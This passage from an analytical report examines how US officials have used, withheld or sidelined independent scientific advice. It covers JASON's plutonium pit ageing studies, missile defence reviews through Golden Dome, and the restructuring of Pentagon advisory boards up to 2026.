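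JASON's charge also assumed new production. One of its two questions was what else would be prudent "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability". JASON endorsed that capability without being asked whether the country needed it. The group also had reason to be grateful to the NNSA, which had rescued its contract that year. None of this shows that JASON's members doubted their advice, and their criticism of the laboratories did not flatter the sponsor. But the letter contained too little public evidence to support a recommendation to build factories.

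In its covering letter to the Senate, NNSA (2020) agreed with JASON and restated its plan to make at least 80 pits a year. Spaulding traces that target to 2009 and 2010, and Congress had written it into law before the letter.

### The 2026 study

Congress ordered a fuller study in its energy and water spending act for 2024, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026). JASON's public summary of the study, *Plutonium Aging* (25 March 2026), reports that some effects of ageing began to appear after 2010, and that the NNSA responded by starting a ten-year research plan in 2021. The first five years of research found gradual changes that "do not call into question present weapons performance".

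The summary gives no lifetime in years, so it neither confirms nor withdraws the 2006 figure. JASON expected the laboratories to produce updated assessments for each type of warhead by fiscal year 2030. It cautioned them about statistical analyses of old data collected for other purposes, and wanted outside experts to review such work before officials relied on it. It also wanted faster progress on subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A new underground facility for these experiments was behind schedule.

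JASON again supported production, but less urgently. It wrote that the agency must give priority to the experiments, "along with establishing pit production capabilities that may be needed" if ageing causes trouble later. It did not specify a number of pits or a date.

### When production would have to start

If the NNSA wants to replace every pit before it wears out, beginning with the oldest, when it must start production depends on how long pits last, how many need replacing and how fast the factories work. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimated the stockpile at about 3,700 warheads. Nearly all the pits date from 1978 to 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

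1. At 80 pits a year, replacing 3,700 takes about 46 years.
2. The last old pits to go are those made in 1989.
3. If pits last 100 years, these wear out in 2089.
4. Production must start 46 years before that, in 2043.

The same calculation gives very different dates for other lifetimes. The last column covers only the roughly 1,700 warheads that the Federation of American Scientists (2025) counted as deployed. Supplying those with new pits would take about 21 years.

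| Assumed lifetime | Latest start to replace all 3,700 | Latest start to replace 1,700 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 1988 | 2013 |
| 60 years | 2003 | 2028 |
| 85 years | 2028 | 2053 |
| 100 years | 2043 | 2068 |
| 150 years | 2093 | 2118 |

Each extra year of pit life delays the deadline for starting production by a year. Under the old estimate of 45 years, production would have had to start before the factory had finished making the current pits. The laboratories' estimate of 85 years puts the deadline at 2028, which partly supports those who want to hurry, although 85 was a minimum. The planned factories will probably not reach 80 pits a year by then. Los Alamos in New Mexico is to make 30 a year and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina 50. Arms Control Today's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* reported that the Savannah River plant is due for completion in September 2035. If full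 production began that year, the last old pit would be about 92 years old when it was replaced.

The number of warheads matters as much as how long their pits last. Von Hippel explained the target of 80 pits a year as 4,000 pits divided by 50 years, and asked why the country should remake twice as many as it deploys. Faster production would also allow a later start. In its 2026 draft environmental study, the NNSA considered making up to 205 pits a year. At that rate, if pits last a century, the agency could wait until 2071 to begin and replace all 3,700 in 18 years.

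The example simplifies by assuming that every type of pit has the same lifetime and that the factories reach full speed at once. A slow start would bring the deadline forward, and Los Alamos had produced only one certified pit by May 2025. The example also assumes that new pits replace old ones, but the first are for a new missile warhead, the W87-1. Garwin and von Hippel pointed out that the NNSA plans 800 of these for 400 missiles, which already have enough modern warheads to carry one each.

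### The blacked-out summary

JASON's 2026 summary reached the NNSA while the agency was seeking public comments on its plans for the two factories. In its draft environmental study, the agency argued that new pits were needed partly "to mitigate risks associated with plutonium aging", a passage quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026). On 6 July lawyers for groups that had sued over the plans asked for JASON's summary. They complained that the agency had not released it even though members of Congress had asked for it, according to Savannah River Site Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026). The comment period closed on 16 July.

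The day before it closed, the Union of Concerned Scientists published its copy of the unclassified summary, in which the NNSA had redacted everything except the cover and page headings. Officials cited an exemption that protects internal advice and deliberations, which the Department of Agriculture had also used to withhold JASON's report on crop forecasting. Dylan Spaulding, the group's physicist, asked whether the agency was suppressing science that conflicted with its programme, since it would have had every reason to publish a supportive study.

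On 7 August the NNSA released the text but still withheld the full report. The day before, its head, Brandon Williams, had told a conference that Los Alamos was speeding up and aiming for 100 pits by December 2028, as Salem (2026) reported in *Williams*.

The cover gave "critical technology" as the reason for the restriction, but the released pages describe the research only in general terms, and the NNSA had let the public read JASON's two earlier summaries. That makes a security reason hard to believe. Spaulding's suspicion is plausible, but no public document shows why officials blacked out the text, and cautious lawyers could have done it without being told to protect the programme. Whatever the motive, the public had to comment on an argument about ageing without seeing the latest evidence on it.

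### What each side quotes

Both sides in the argument over production can find support in JASON's words.

| Study | Words that help supporters of production | Words that help critics |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | None on plutonium, so the NNSA stressed that other parts age too | "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" |
| 2019 | "as expeditiously as possible" | No "impending issues for the stockpile" |
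| 2026 | The NNSA "must prioritize" experiments "along with establishing pit production capabilities" | "do not call into question present weapons performance", and capabilities that "may be needed" |

The 2019 phrase has been the most useful to supporters. The trade newspaper Defense Daily reported it under the headline *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Plutonium Pit Complex*, and according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, the director of Los Alamos, Thom Mason, cited it to justify the programme. In 2021 Mason made the strongest argument for production. He admitted of the old pits that "we can't prove that they will fail", but said that nobody could prove they would work either, and he wanted to remove the doubt by making new ones. But new pits would also have uncertainties, because the laboratories could not test them in a nuclear explosion and changes in manufacturing might alter the metal.

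Critics sometimes overstate what the 2026 summary found. Nuclear Watch New Mexico concluded that little, if anything, had changed since 2006, but JASON reported effects that scientists had not seen before 2010. The summary line of *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) calls ageing a problem that "elite scientists say doesn't exist". JASON wrote that pits are ageing, though slowly, and made no promise about their performance in later decades. In the article itself, Spaulding and Asplund argue more carefully that JASON repeated its support for production "without the urgency" of 2019. They are right that nothing in the 2026 summary supports a rate of 80 pits a year, let alone 205.

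Congress's order for the study led JASON to examine the NNSA's research again, and the agency had little reason to want the main finding. But the order did not get the summary to the public promptly, and the full report is still secret. The study also could not remove the legal requirement to produce pits, which Congress itself had imposed. The NNSA argued in its draft environmental study that Congress's demands, including an instruction to make pits at both sites, limited its options, according to Arms Control Today's *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* (2026). A letter published by Senator Warren's office complained that the agency was going ahead with new pits even though the research to show which warheads, if any, need them will not finish until fiscal year 2030.

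## Missile defence from national deployment to Golden Dome, 1998 to 2026

The Pentagon reduced Brilliant Pebbles to a technology demonstration in 1993 but kept working on smaller defences. In 1996 the Clinton administration announced a plan for a national system that could stop a limited attack. The plan, called "3+3", gave engineers three years to develop the system and three more to build it if the government still wanted it. Each interceptor would release a kill vehicle, a small non-nuclear homing device that destroys an incoming warhead by colliding with it.

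### The Welch panel

Kill vehicles kept missing their targets in tests. In 1997 three Pentagon offices, including the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, which ran the programme, jointly asked the Institute for Defense Analyses for a review, according to Government Executive (1998). Larry Welch, a retired general who had led the air force, chaired the panel of 16, which was to assess the risks in the flight tests of four missile defence systems, including the national one.

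The panel reported in February 1998 that the programmes were in a "rush to failure". *Panel Criticizes U.S. 'Rush' To Deploy Missile Defense Systems* (Cerniello, 1998) summarised its evidence. The army's THAAD interceptor and a navy interceptor had each missed in all four attempts. The army had planned 20 THAAD flights in two years, then cut the number to 13 to avoid delaying deployment. The national system was under even more pressure, and the panel thought it "highly unlikely" to keep to its schedule. The panel wanted more time between flights for engineers to correct the faults found in each test. It also complained that officials treated a single hit as grounds for buying operational missiles.

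The Pentagon chose not to publish the report, according to a Washington Post story summarised in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Missile Defence Comment and Developments* (1998), but newspapers were quoting it within weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts Anti-Missile Defense Program* reported that Republican defence experts in Congress said the panel had failed to see how an urgent threat justified unconventional methods. Their reply did not address the panel's main point, that haste had already caused failures and so delayed the weapons.

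Spring (1998), in *The ABM Treaty--Not Political Pressure*, offered a better counterargument. He blamed the 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union, which barred national defences based on ships or in space. He thought upgrading Aegis, the navy's existing air defence system at sea, would be less risky than building a new system on land.

In January 1999 William Cohen, the defence secretary, moved the target date from 2003 to 2005, according to the Arms Control Association. That year Congress made it national policy to deploy a defence as soon as the technology allowed. The Heritage Foundation (2000) wrote that Congress had "rightly ignored" the panel.

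The panel met again in 1999 and found the programme so short of spares that engineers had taken a navigation unit out of one kill vehicle to repair another, according to the text printed as the Arms Control Association's *National Missile Defense Review Committee Report*. Attempts to hit targets resembling long-range warheads above the atmosphere had succeeded twice and failed at least eight times. In a milder third review in June 2000, Welch wrote that the programme was "on track" for the earliest possible capability but that the 2005 date remained high risk. The Arms Control Association reported that the public received only a summary of this third review. The panel had criticised the programme in 1999 even though it had some reason to be gentle, since Welch was by then president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which depended on Pentagon contracts.

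### The ground-based system's test record

Bill Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor, George W. Bush, who withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and set a 2004 deadline for the first interceptors. To meet it, the Pentagon exempted the new system, called Ground-based Midcourse Defense, from its usual rule of testing a weapon before buying it. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), most of the interceptors were put in their silos before any of the same design had hit a target.

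Lewis and Postol (2012) reported in *Ballistic Missile Defense* that the Pentagon began deploying the second model of kill vehicle in 2008, that its first test failed, and that its second, more than two years after deployment began, revealed a design flaw. The estimated cost of repairing the ten interceptors already in place was about $18 million each. Welch's panel had predicted this kind of failure, which happened after the treaty had ended. Spring's argument for ships gained some support in 2020, when an Aegis interceptor destroyed a target of intercontinental range, though under highly favourable conditions.

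Between 1999 and 2024 the ground-based system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests. Only two of the targets had intercontinental range. Testers made any decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. The Pentagon's testing office nevertheless concluded that the full system could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

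At that success rate, four interceptors fired at one target would all miss about 4% of the time, assuming their failures were independent. That assumption would not hold if they shared a design flaw or were all aimed at the same decoy. At four shots per object, the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California could engage only 11 objects, so one warhead with ten convincing decoys would use them all.

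### Striking before the decoys appear

The Physical Society returned to boost-phase defence, which avoids most decoys, in a study completed in 2003 under the physicists Frederick Lamb and Daniel Kleppner. The society set the study's scope and widened it during the work to include space-based interceptors and an airborne laser. Lamb told reporters that the group had needed to do a great deal of original research, according to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense*. The group considered only countermeasures that countries had already deployed, to avoid arguments about what an enemy might invent.

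It concluded that boost-phase defence was impractical, mainly because the defender has so little time. An interceptor on land or at sea would have to start very close to the launch site or fly extremely fast. A 3-megawatt laser could disable a liquid-fuel missile from about 600 kilometres away, but a sturdier solid-fuel missile from only about 300. Stopping a missile's engines early might also drop a live warhead on Canada or China instead of the intended target.

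Richard Garwin thought the study was too pessimistic about how quickly a defender could fire. He argued that a radar 400 kilometres from the launch site could provide the necessary warning. The study group replied in Physics Today's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense Debate Continues* that its fastest timeline already assumed a perfect system, and that it would be unwise to build one with no margin for delay. The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon's renamed programme office, cancelled its fast boost-phase interceptor in 2009.

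The agency then turned to early interception, which means hitting a missile after its engines stop but before it reaches the top of its path. In August 2011 it publicly promised this capability by 2020. A month later the Pentagon-appointed Defense Science Board (DSB) reported that the goal was "not realistically achievable", even on the most optimistic assumptions about sensors and interceptors. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, described the episode in *Back to the Drawing Board* (Coyle, 2013). The board's task force told the agency that early interception was not a useful objective in itself. It recommended fast interceptors, long-range sensors and quick communications, placed fairly near the country that owned the missiles. It also warned that firing at debris or decoys would have a "devastating" effect on the supply of interceptors.

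Congress had meanwhile told the Pentagon to have JASON study how well the defence could tell warheads from decoys. JASON finished the study in 2010 and advised the agency to give government-sponsored laboratories and academic groups full inside knowledge of its programmes, so that these groups could criticise the programmes and play the attacker. The agency released an unclassified summary seven years later.

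### The National Academies' review and its critics

In 2009 Congress ordered a broader review from the National Academies. *Report recommends cost-effective plan to strengthen US defense against ballistic missile attacks* (2012) quotes the review's charge, which was to assess whether boost-phase defences were feasible, practical and affordable, and to compare them with other ways of stopping a limited attack by a country such as Iran or North Korea. David Montague and Walter Slocombe chaired the review. Montague had run a missile division at Lockheed, according to the National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012).

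The committee met 15 times and received briefings from the Missile Defense Agency, but learned very little from them about separating warheads from decoys. When it asked for sensor data from all the flight tests, the agency "did not appear to know where to find them". The committee had to track down scientists who had analysed earlier experiments and whose funding had ended years before.

The committee last met in July 2011, but the agency's review of the text delayed publication for 14 months. In April 2012 the chairmen bypassed the delay by sending the main conclusions to a House subcommittee. They could do this partly because Congress had ordered the study and clearly had an interest in its findings.

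The committee advised the Pentagon to spend nothing more on boost-phase defence. It called the ground-based system "deficient" by every basic standard of a cost-effective defence, and proposed a replacement with three main parts:

1. Faster interceptors, some of them at a new site in the north-eastern United States
2. Five new radars using a short wavelength called X-band, which shows finer detail
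3. A method called shoot-look-shoot, in which the defender checks the result of each shot before firing again

One example in the report follows a missile launched from the Middle East. The defender fires at it from Poland 190 and 526 seconds after its launch, then from Maine at 772 and 1,411 seconds. The missile would arrive about 34 minutes after launch.

Supporters of expansion used the report selectively. The Republican-controlled House voted for an East Coast site by the end of 2015, and Representative Michael Turner said the report validated the plan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Report Critiques U.S. Missile Defense*. But the committee expected its redesigned system to take at least six to eight years. The final law ordered only a study of possible sites. The Pentagon cancelled a tracking satellite programme that the committee had condemned, but otherwise chose gradual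 improvements to its existing system.

Independent physicists had different objections to the report. George Lewis and Theodore Postol argued that the committee had underestimated the range of a boost-phase defence by a factor of three to four, because it assumed an interceptor that was too slow and a target that burned too fast. They also calculated that the proposed radars were far too small to tell warheads from decoys at the necessary distance. Garwin agreed about the radars. *Garwin Comments on National Academies’ Missile Defense Report* (Wright, 2012) quotes him as adding that the whole design depended on recognising warheads, and that the committee offered no way to do so when balloons disguised them.

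Lewis and Postol told SpaceNews that they had raised their concerns before publication and been told there were "no bureaucratic mechanisms" for taking them into account. The Academies' press office did not reply to the newspaper by its deadline. When Montague launched the report, he had answered a narrower question about the DSB's finding that the Aegis ships' radar was inadequate for defending Europe. He agreed with the finding but said that other radars would do the tracking there. His answer did not cover the size of the new X-band radars.

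Coyle, who largely admired the report, accepted the central criticism. He noted that neither the committee nor the DSB had explained how to pick out the warhead, but that neither had a charter to work it out. Later events partly supported each side on missile burn times. The committee and the 2003 study had both assumed 240 seconds for a liquid-fuel missile. North Korea's Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, which makes interception easier, but its newer solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170.

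### The arithmetic of interceptors in orbit

Interceptors in space can pass over countries where the United States cannot put a base, but they cannot stay there. Anything in a low orbit has to keep circling the Earth, which also turns beneath it. The defender therefore needs enough interceptors for one to be within reach whenever an enemy chooses to launch. The Physical Society's 2025 study worked this out for a single Hwasong-15:

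1. Sensors detect the missile 45 seconds after launch, and computers need another 20 seconds to work out where to aim. An interceptor can leave at 65 seconds.
2. The last useful moment to hit the missile is 285 seconds after launch, so the interceptor has 220 seconds to get there.
3. With a top speed of 4 kilometres a second, it can reach missiles up to about 1,000 kilometres from where its carrier would then be.
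4. Guaranteeing that one interceptor is always within that distance takes about 400 of them.

By a rough calculation, three or four of the 400 interceptors on average could attack the missile, and the rest would be over other parts of the world. An interceptor with a reach of 1,000 kilometres covers a circle of about 3 million square kilometres. The study spread its interceptors over a belt between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south, which covers about 360 million square kilometres, so each one is within reach of a given spot less than 1% of the time.

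The Hwasong-18 leaves much less time. Even if an interceptor starts 45 seconds after the missile's launch, it must hit by 165 seconds, so it has 120 seconds to fly instead of 220. It spends about the first 40 of those gathering speed, so its reach falls by roughly half. Each interceptor then covers a quarter of the area, and the defender needs four times as many, or 1,600.

An enemy can also launch several missiles at once. Replacement interceptors take about 200 seconds to move into position, so if the launches are closer together than that, each missile needs an interceptor already in place.

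| Attack | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s together | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s together | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures favour the defence because they are based on the assumptions that every interceptor works, no countermeasure fools it, and the system does not try to protect Alaska or the most northern cities. Clever placement of the orbits might cut the numbers by up to half, though the full saving was doubtful, according to the study.

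Using costs from the Academies' 2012 report, the study put the price of 5,500 interceptors at $100 billion to $180 billion. It estimated that countering each extra $20 million missile would cost the defender about 1,000 times as much as the missile cost the attacker. The study acknowledged that cheaper rockets weaken this argument. The 550 extra interceptors needed for one more Hwasong-15 would weigh 330 tonnes with their carriers. If the Pentagon could build and launch them for about $3 million a tonne, as SpaceX planned to do with its Starlink communications satellites, they would cost about $1 billion. That is still 50 times the price of the missile, and panels in the early 1960s had objected to a ratio of 15 to 1.

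### Golden Dome

A week after returning to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a defence, including interceptors in space, against missiles, aircraft and drones from any adversary, including Russia and China. In May Trump announced that the government had chosen a design for the system, called Golden Dome, and that it would be working before his term ended and would cost $175 billion, according to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*.

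The study that the Physical Society published a month after the order was a revised edition of its 2022 report, not a review of Golden Dome. The society had commissioned the report itself and based it on public information. Its authors included scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore, as well as Coyle and Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of missile defence. They asked whether the United States could, within 15 years, stop one North Korean missile or ten launched together, and did not consider attacks by Russia or China. They concluded that a reliable defence was unlikely even against the North Korean attack.

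The Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the first edition, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). Seven months later, the society admitted errors that had understated the effectiveness of a new plan for shooting down missiles, according to The New York Times' *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense* (2022). According to the revised edition, interceptors carried by drones near North Korea might protect the whole continental United States from the Hwasong-15 if the drones could safely fly 100 kilometres offshore and fire without delay, but they could not protect all of it from the Hwasong-18.

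In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system like Golden Dome would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Its analysts had to model a notional design, which had 7,800 interceptors in space, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* (2026). By the Physical Society's arithmetic, that many could defend against about 14 Hwasong-15s or two Hwasong-18s, with 30 seconds to decide. This comparison is rough because the budget office may have assumed a different interceptor. The office also wrote that the system would not be "an impenetrable shield" or fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

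In September 2026 the Foreign Policy Research Institute published a model, paid for by a private foundation, of how many space interceptors would be needed against different adversaries. The following month Lamb and Grego went further than the Physical Society's study they had led. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026), they saw no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They also reported that the programme's leaders now planned to begin with the smaller task of defending against a strike on American leaders or an attack by a country such as North Korea.

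General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejected the budget office's estimate as based on bad data, according to a Breaking Defense report that Lamb and Grego cite. The administration's own figure was about $185 billion. Outsiders cannot easily tell which figure is right, because most details of the design are still secret. But Guetlein had already conceded part of the critics' case. The president's order had required space-based interceptors, yet Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility of Space-Based Interceptors* reported that in April 2026 he told a House subcommittee that if boost-phase interception from space was "not affordable and scalable, we will not produce it".

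The published reviews do not show whether the government has asked an official panel if Golden Dome can work. It may have done so in secret, since even a summary of JASON's 2010 study took seven years to become public. The budget office is an official body, but it mainly studied cost. Guetlein's condition also concerned cost and scale, so an interceptor could meet it and still miss its target.

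## Removing and replacing the advisers, 2002 to 2026

Officials who dislike what their advisers find, or might find, can also remove them. The Oppenheimer hearing of 1954 and Nixon's abolition of the president's science committee in 1973 both had mixed causes, as have most dismissals since. A new defence secretary may want people he trusts, or may believe that two boards do the same job. To show that a dismissal was retaliation, a critic needs an unwelcome finding, an official who resented it and some sign that the stated reason is untrue. The public evidence in the cases since 2002 does not establish all three. Whatever its cause, a dismissal can still make the remaining advisers more careful, particularly if nobody tells them why it happened.

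### JASON's break with DARPA

In 2002 JASON's main sponsor was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for early research on military technology. Other agencies paid for their JASON studies through DARPA's contract. DARPA tried to decide who would join the group, and when JASON refused to allow this, DARPA ended the contract.

DARPA's stated reason was that JASON, whose members were mostly physicists, had not kept up with the agency's newer interests, such as information technology. The complaint was fair, since half the members were still physicists nine years later. But it does not fully explain DARPA's demand to choose members itself, because the agency could have pressed JASON to recruit computer scientists. As far as the public record shows, the quarrel was over control of the membership, not over anything JASON had found.

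The dispute ended with a change of management. The MITRE Corporation would run JASON and answer directly to the Pentagon's research chief, who ranked above DARPA, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). JASON had kept its rule about members, but it still depended on one Pentagon office for the contract that every other agency used.

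### The contract that carried everyone's work

That office cancelled the arrangement in 2019. An official who knew the contract explained how it worked in FAS's *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS):

1. The defence secretary's office signed a five-year agreement with MITRE to manage JASON. The agreement set the terms but did not order any work.
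2. An agency that wanted a study placed a "task order" under the agreement. Each order was in effect a small contract of its own.
3. JASON did the study for that agency, which might have nothing to do with defence. Its customers included the Census Bureau and the Department of Health and Human Services as well as the Central Intelligence Agency.

Agencies placed orders under a shared agreement, which saved each of them from negotiating a full contract for a single summer's work. That agreement expired on 31 March 2019, and no agency could place an order without it. The Pentagon had begun arranging a new one in November 2018, had invited bids, and planned to choose a winner in mid-March. On 28 March it cancelled the competition and offered a contract that covered one study and that other agencies could not use.

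A Pentagon spokesperson, Heather Babb, said that the department now needed "only one study, rather than multiple studies", and that the change made the most economic sense. The Pentagon may well have needed fewer studies, but it could have saved the same money by keeping the agreement and ordering only one, because the other agencies paid for theirs. Saving money also does not explain why it ran a competition for four months and dropped it three days before the old agreement expired. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had studies under way with JASON, but when Representative Jim Cooper asked its head, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, about the cancellation at a hearing in April, she could say only that her staff were still finding out more.

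Steven Aftergood of the FAS suspected that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part. Physics World reported this as speculation, and he did not name a study that had angered anyone. The official who explained the contract did not know the reason, and the Pentagon's research office refused to discuss it. The offer of one study counts somewhat against Aftergood's theory, since an office that wanted to silence JASON would be unlikely to have offered to hire it again. Indifference would explain the facts about as well as hostility, since an office that no longer had much use for JASON might not have cared what happened to the group's other customers.

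The effect on JASON was serious either way, because it had no money beyond the end of April. The NNSA was considering three new studies of the nuclear stockpile, and on 25 April it offered JASON a temporary contract much like the cancelled one, to run for eight months from 1 June. JASON had until 11 May to accept. The National Science Foundation had also approached JASON in March about a study of whether foreign researchers funded by the foundation might be a security risk, which JASON delivered in December.

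On 3 May House and Senate members of both parties wrote to the acting defence secretary. They warned that the cancellation could damage national security by depriving several agencies of "sober and sound advice", and asked him to find JASON a permanent home in the research office, another Pentagon office or the NNSA. FAS commented that forcing an indifferent research office to remain the sponsor would be pointless. That December Congress endorsed the shared contract in its report on the annual defence bill.

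JASON survived because it had other customers and Congress valued its advice. But the customer that rescued it was the NNSA, whose plutonium research JASON was reviewing that year, which created a potential conflict of interest.

In 2019 the navy closed its Naval Research Advisory Committee, which Congress had created in 1946. Cooper mentioned the closure at the same hearing. FAS treated it and the JASON decision as parts of a trend towards limiting independent advice, but gave no official reason for the closure and identified no finding that might have provoked it. Two decisions by different offices are weak evidence of a common policy. President Trump's order that June is better evidence. It required agencies to close at least a third of the advisory committees that neither Congress nor a president had required, which showed that he wanted fewer committees in general. But the order did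 not apply to JASON, which is not a federal advisory committee.

### Two administrations clear the boards

The defence secretary appoints most members of the Pentagon's own boards, so he can remove them much more easily. In November 2020, about three weeks after Trump lost the presidential election, the Pentagon removed 11 members of the Defense Policy Board, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Madeleine Albright. It said the removals were part of changes it had long considered. In December it removed nine members of the Defense Business Board and named new ones, including Corey Lewandowski and David Bossie, who had helped run Trump's 2016 campaign.

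Critics suspected that the administration was rewarding loyal supporters before it left office. The choice of two campaign managers for a board on business practice supports that suspicion fairly well. The idea that officials were punishing the boards for their advice has less support, because neither board's work had caused a public quarrel like the one over Safeguard.

The next defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, went much further. Early in 2021 he suspended nearly all the Pentagon's advisory committees and ended the service of hundreds of members while officials reviewed whether each committee was worth keeping. His spokesman cited the rush of appointments in the last weeks of the Trump administration. The timing makes this explanation credible, but Austin's order also removed members of the Defense Science Board (DSB) who had nothing to do with those appointments. Removing nearly everyone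 avoided the charge of partisanship that removing only the late appointees would have brought, but it left the department without some of its technical advisers for months. Austin later let the main boards resume with members his administration had approved.

No one has shown that either episode was a reprisal for a technical finding. But together they made it more normal for a new administration to replace the boards, which gives members a reason to think about who will be in office next year. The pattern continued in 2025, when Pete Hegseth oversaw what *Hegseth to chair Pentagon's new Homeland Defense advisory board* (Seck, 2026) called a "purge" of the Pentagon's advisory committees.

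### The boards of 2026

In 2026 Hegseth created or refilled four bodies.

| Body | Led by | Members | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Technology and Innovation Board | Mitch Nikolich, a former Pentagon research official | 33 | Military science and technology |
| Defense Policy Board | Robert Lighthizer, a former US trade representative | 15 | Strategy, the size and shape of the forces, and modernisation |
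| Homeland Defense Board | Hegseth | Up to 20 | The military's part in defending US territory |
| Project Meridian | Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich | 21 | Weapons and technologies for future wars |

The first of these came from merging the Defense Science Board with the ten-year-old Defense Innovation Board. When the Department of War announced the merger, it blamed "indecisive overlapping groups" for delaying results to the troops. When it finished appointing the members, it promised "one voice for innovation" in place of competing recommendations.

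There is a reasonable case for this. Outside advice can arrive too late to be useful, as when the National Academies' review of missile defence took about three years. An official with two conflicting reports can pick the more convenient one or use the conflict as an excuse to do nothing. According to the news site Defense One, auditors, lawmakers and military leaders had complained for years about how slowly the Pentagon turned research into weapons.

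The two boards' work does not seem to have overlapped much, however. The Defense Innovation Board, whose members had included the technology executive Eric Schmidt, advised on subjects such as cloud computing and proposed the ethical principles for artificial intelligence that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The DSB mostly wrote reports on specific military problems, such as how to reform weapons testing. Competing recommendations can also be useful. In 1989 JASON and the DSB both reviewed Brilliant Pebbles, and it was the DSB that told the Pentagon not to put the interceptors into its official plan yet. A single board might have given the same warning, but the defence secretary would have had no second report to compare it with.

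The new board has plenty of technical knowledge. Michael Anastasio directed both the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories, and Steven Walker and Victoria Coleman each ran DARPA. The official list gives doctorates for 15 of the 33 members. Some members come from business or politics. David Norquist has led the main trade association for defence contractors, and Shaun Maguire is an investor at Sequoia Capital, which has backed Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Christopher Miller was the acting defence secretary during the removals of late 2020.

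When Hegseth announced the merger, it was unclear whether the board would meet in public, as the Defense Innovation Board had done, or in private like the DSB. Its three-day meeting in May, on whether to give the missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific the formal status of a major test range, was closed. The Department of Defense said in its notice that members would discuss and vote on classified matters, which officials could not separate from the rest without making the meeting useless. The subject plausibly required secrecy, although the board might have been able to discuss how to manage and pay for a range in an open session. Congress had ordered the review, so the answer should reach someone outside the Pentagon. The review is a poor test of the board's candour because no flagship programme depends on its outcome.

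The Pentagon was also cutting other checks on its programmes. It had halved the size of the office that oversees weapons testing by the armed services. A former senior official told Defense One that leaders were right to remove waste and duplication from testing, but were "probably implementing it in the dumbest way possible".

The Defense Policy Board, which dates from 1985, deals with strategy more than science, but its advice on modernisation can affect what the Pentagon buys. *Pete Hegseth Unveils New Defense Policy Board Members* (Jamison, 2026) lists the 15 people appointed in June. At least two have had ties to the arms industry. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm has invested in Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, and Mike Garcia was an executive at the missile maker Raytheon before he entered Congress. The problem is not new, since earlier boards also had industry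 members, and Garcia's former job does not show what he will advise.

The Homeland Defense Board, announced in September, is unusual because Hegseth both chairs it and receives its advice. Three of his subordinates have seats, one of them as vice-chair, and each military branch supplies one civilian and one officer. Hegseth or his deputy may appoint the rest. Yet the founding documents, which Seck quoted, justify the board by the need for "consensus-based, independent, and external peer review". Members who thought a plan of Hegseth's would not work would have to tell him so in a meeting he was running, and many of them would be his employees. Leading the discussion himself might, however, get him faster and more practical advice. Hegseth created the board less than eight months after the Pentagon had complained of having too many boards.

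### The lawsuit over Project Meridian

Hegseth announced Project Meridian on 30 September 2026. Its co-directors are Musk, Anduril founder Luckey and former House Speaker Gingrich. The memorandum authorising it is only four paragraphs long (Turse 2026, *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*). The group has 120 days to identify the weapons and technologies that troops will need to "dominate" future battlefields, and to propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, oversees the work. According to *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc 2026), the Pentagon has promised a public report with a classified annex, which is more than JASON's sponsors usually promise.

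The charge does not cover whether these weapons are likely to work, or what the country might do without them. Members could fulfil it honestly and still produce a list of things for the Pentagon to buy, and many of them work for possible sellers. Obis (2026), in *Pentagon Sued Over Its Project Meridian Advisory Committee*, reported that SpaceX had received more than $8 billion in defence contracts in 2026 and that Anduril had secured about $25 billion. Other members include senior figures at the software company Oracle and the weapons maker Axon. According to the groups suing the Pentagon, 19 of the 21 members work in the private sector.

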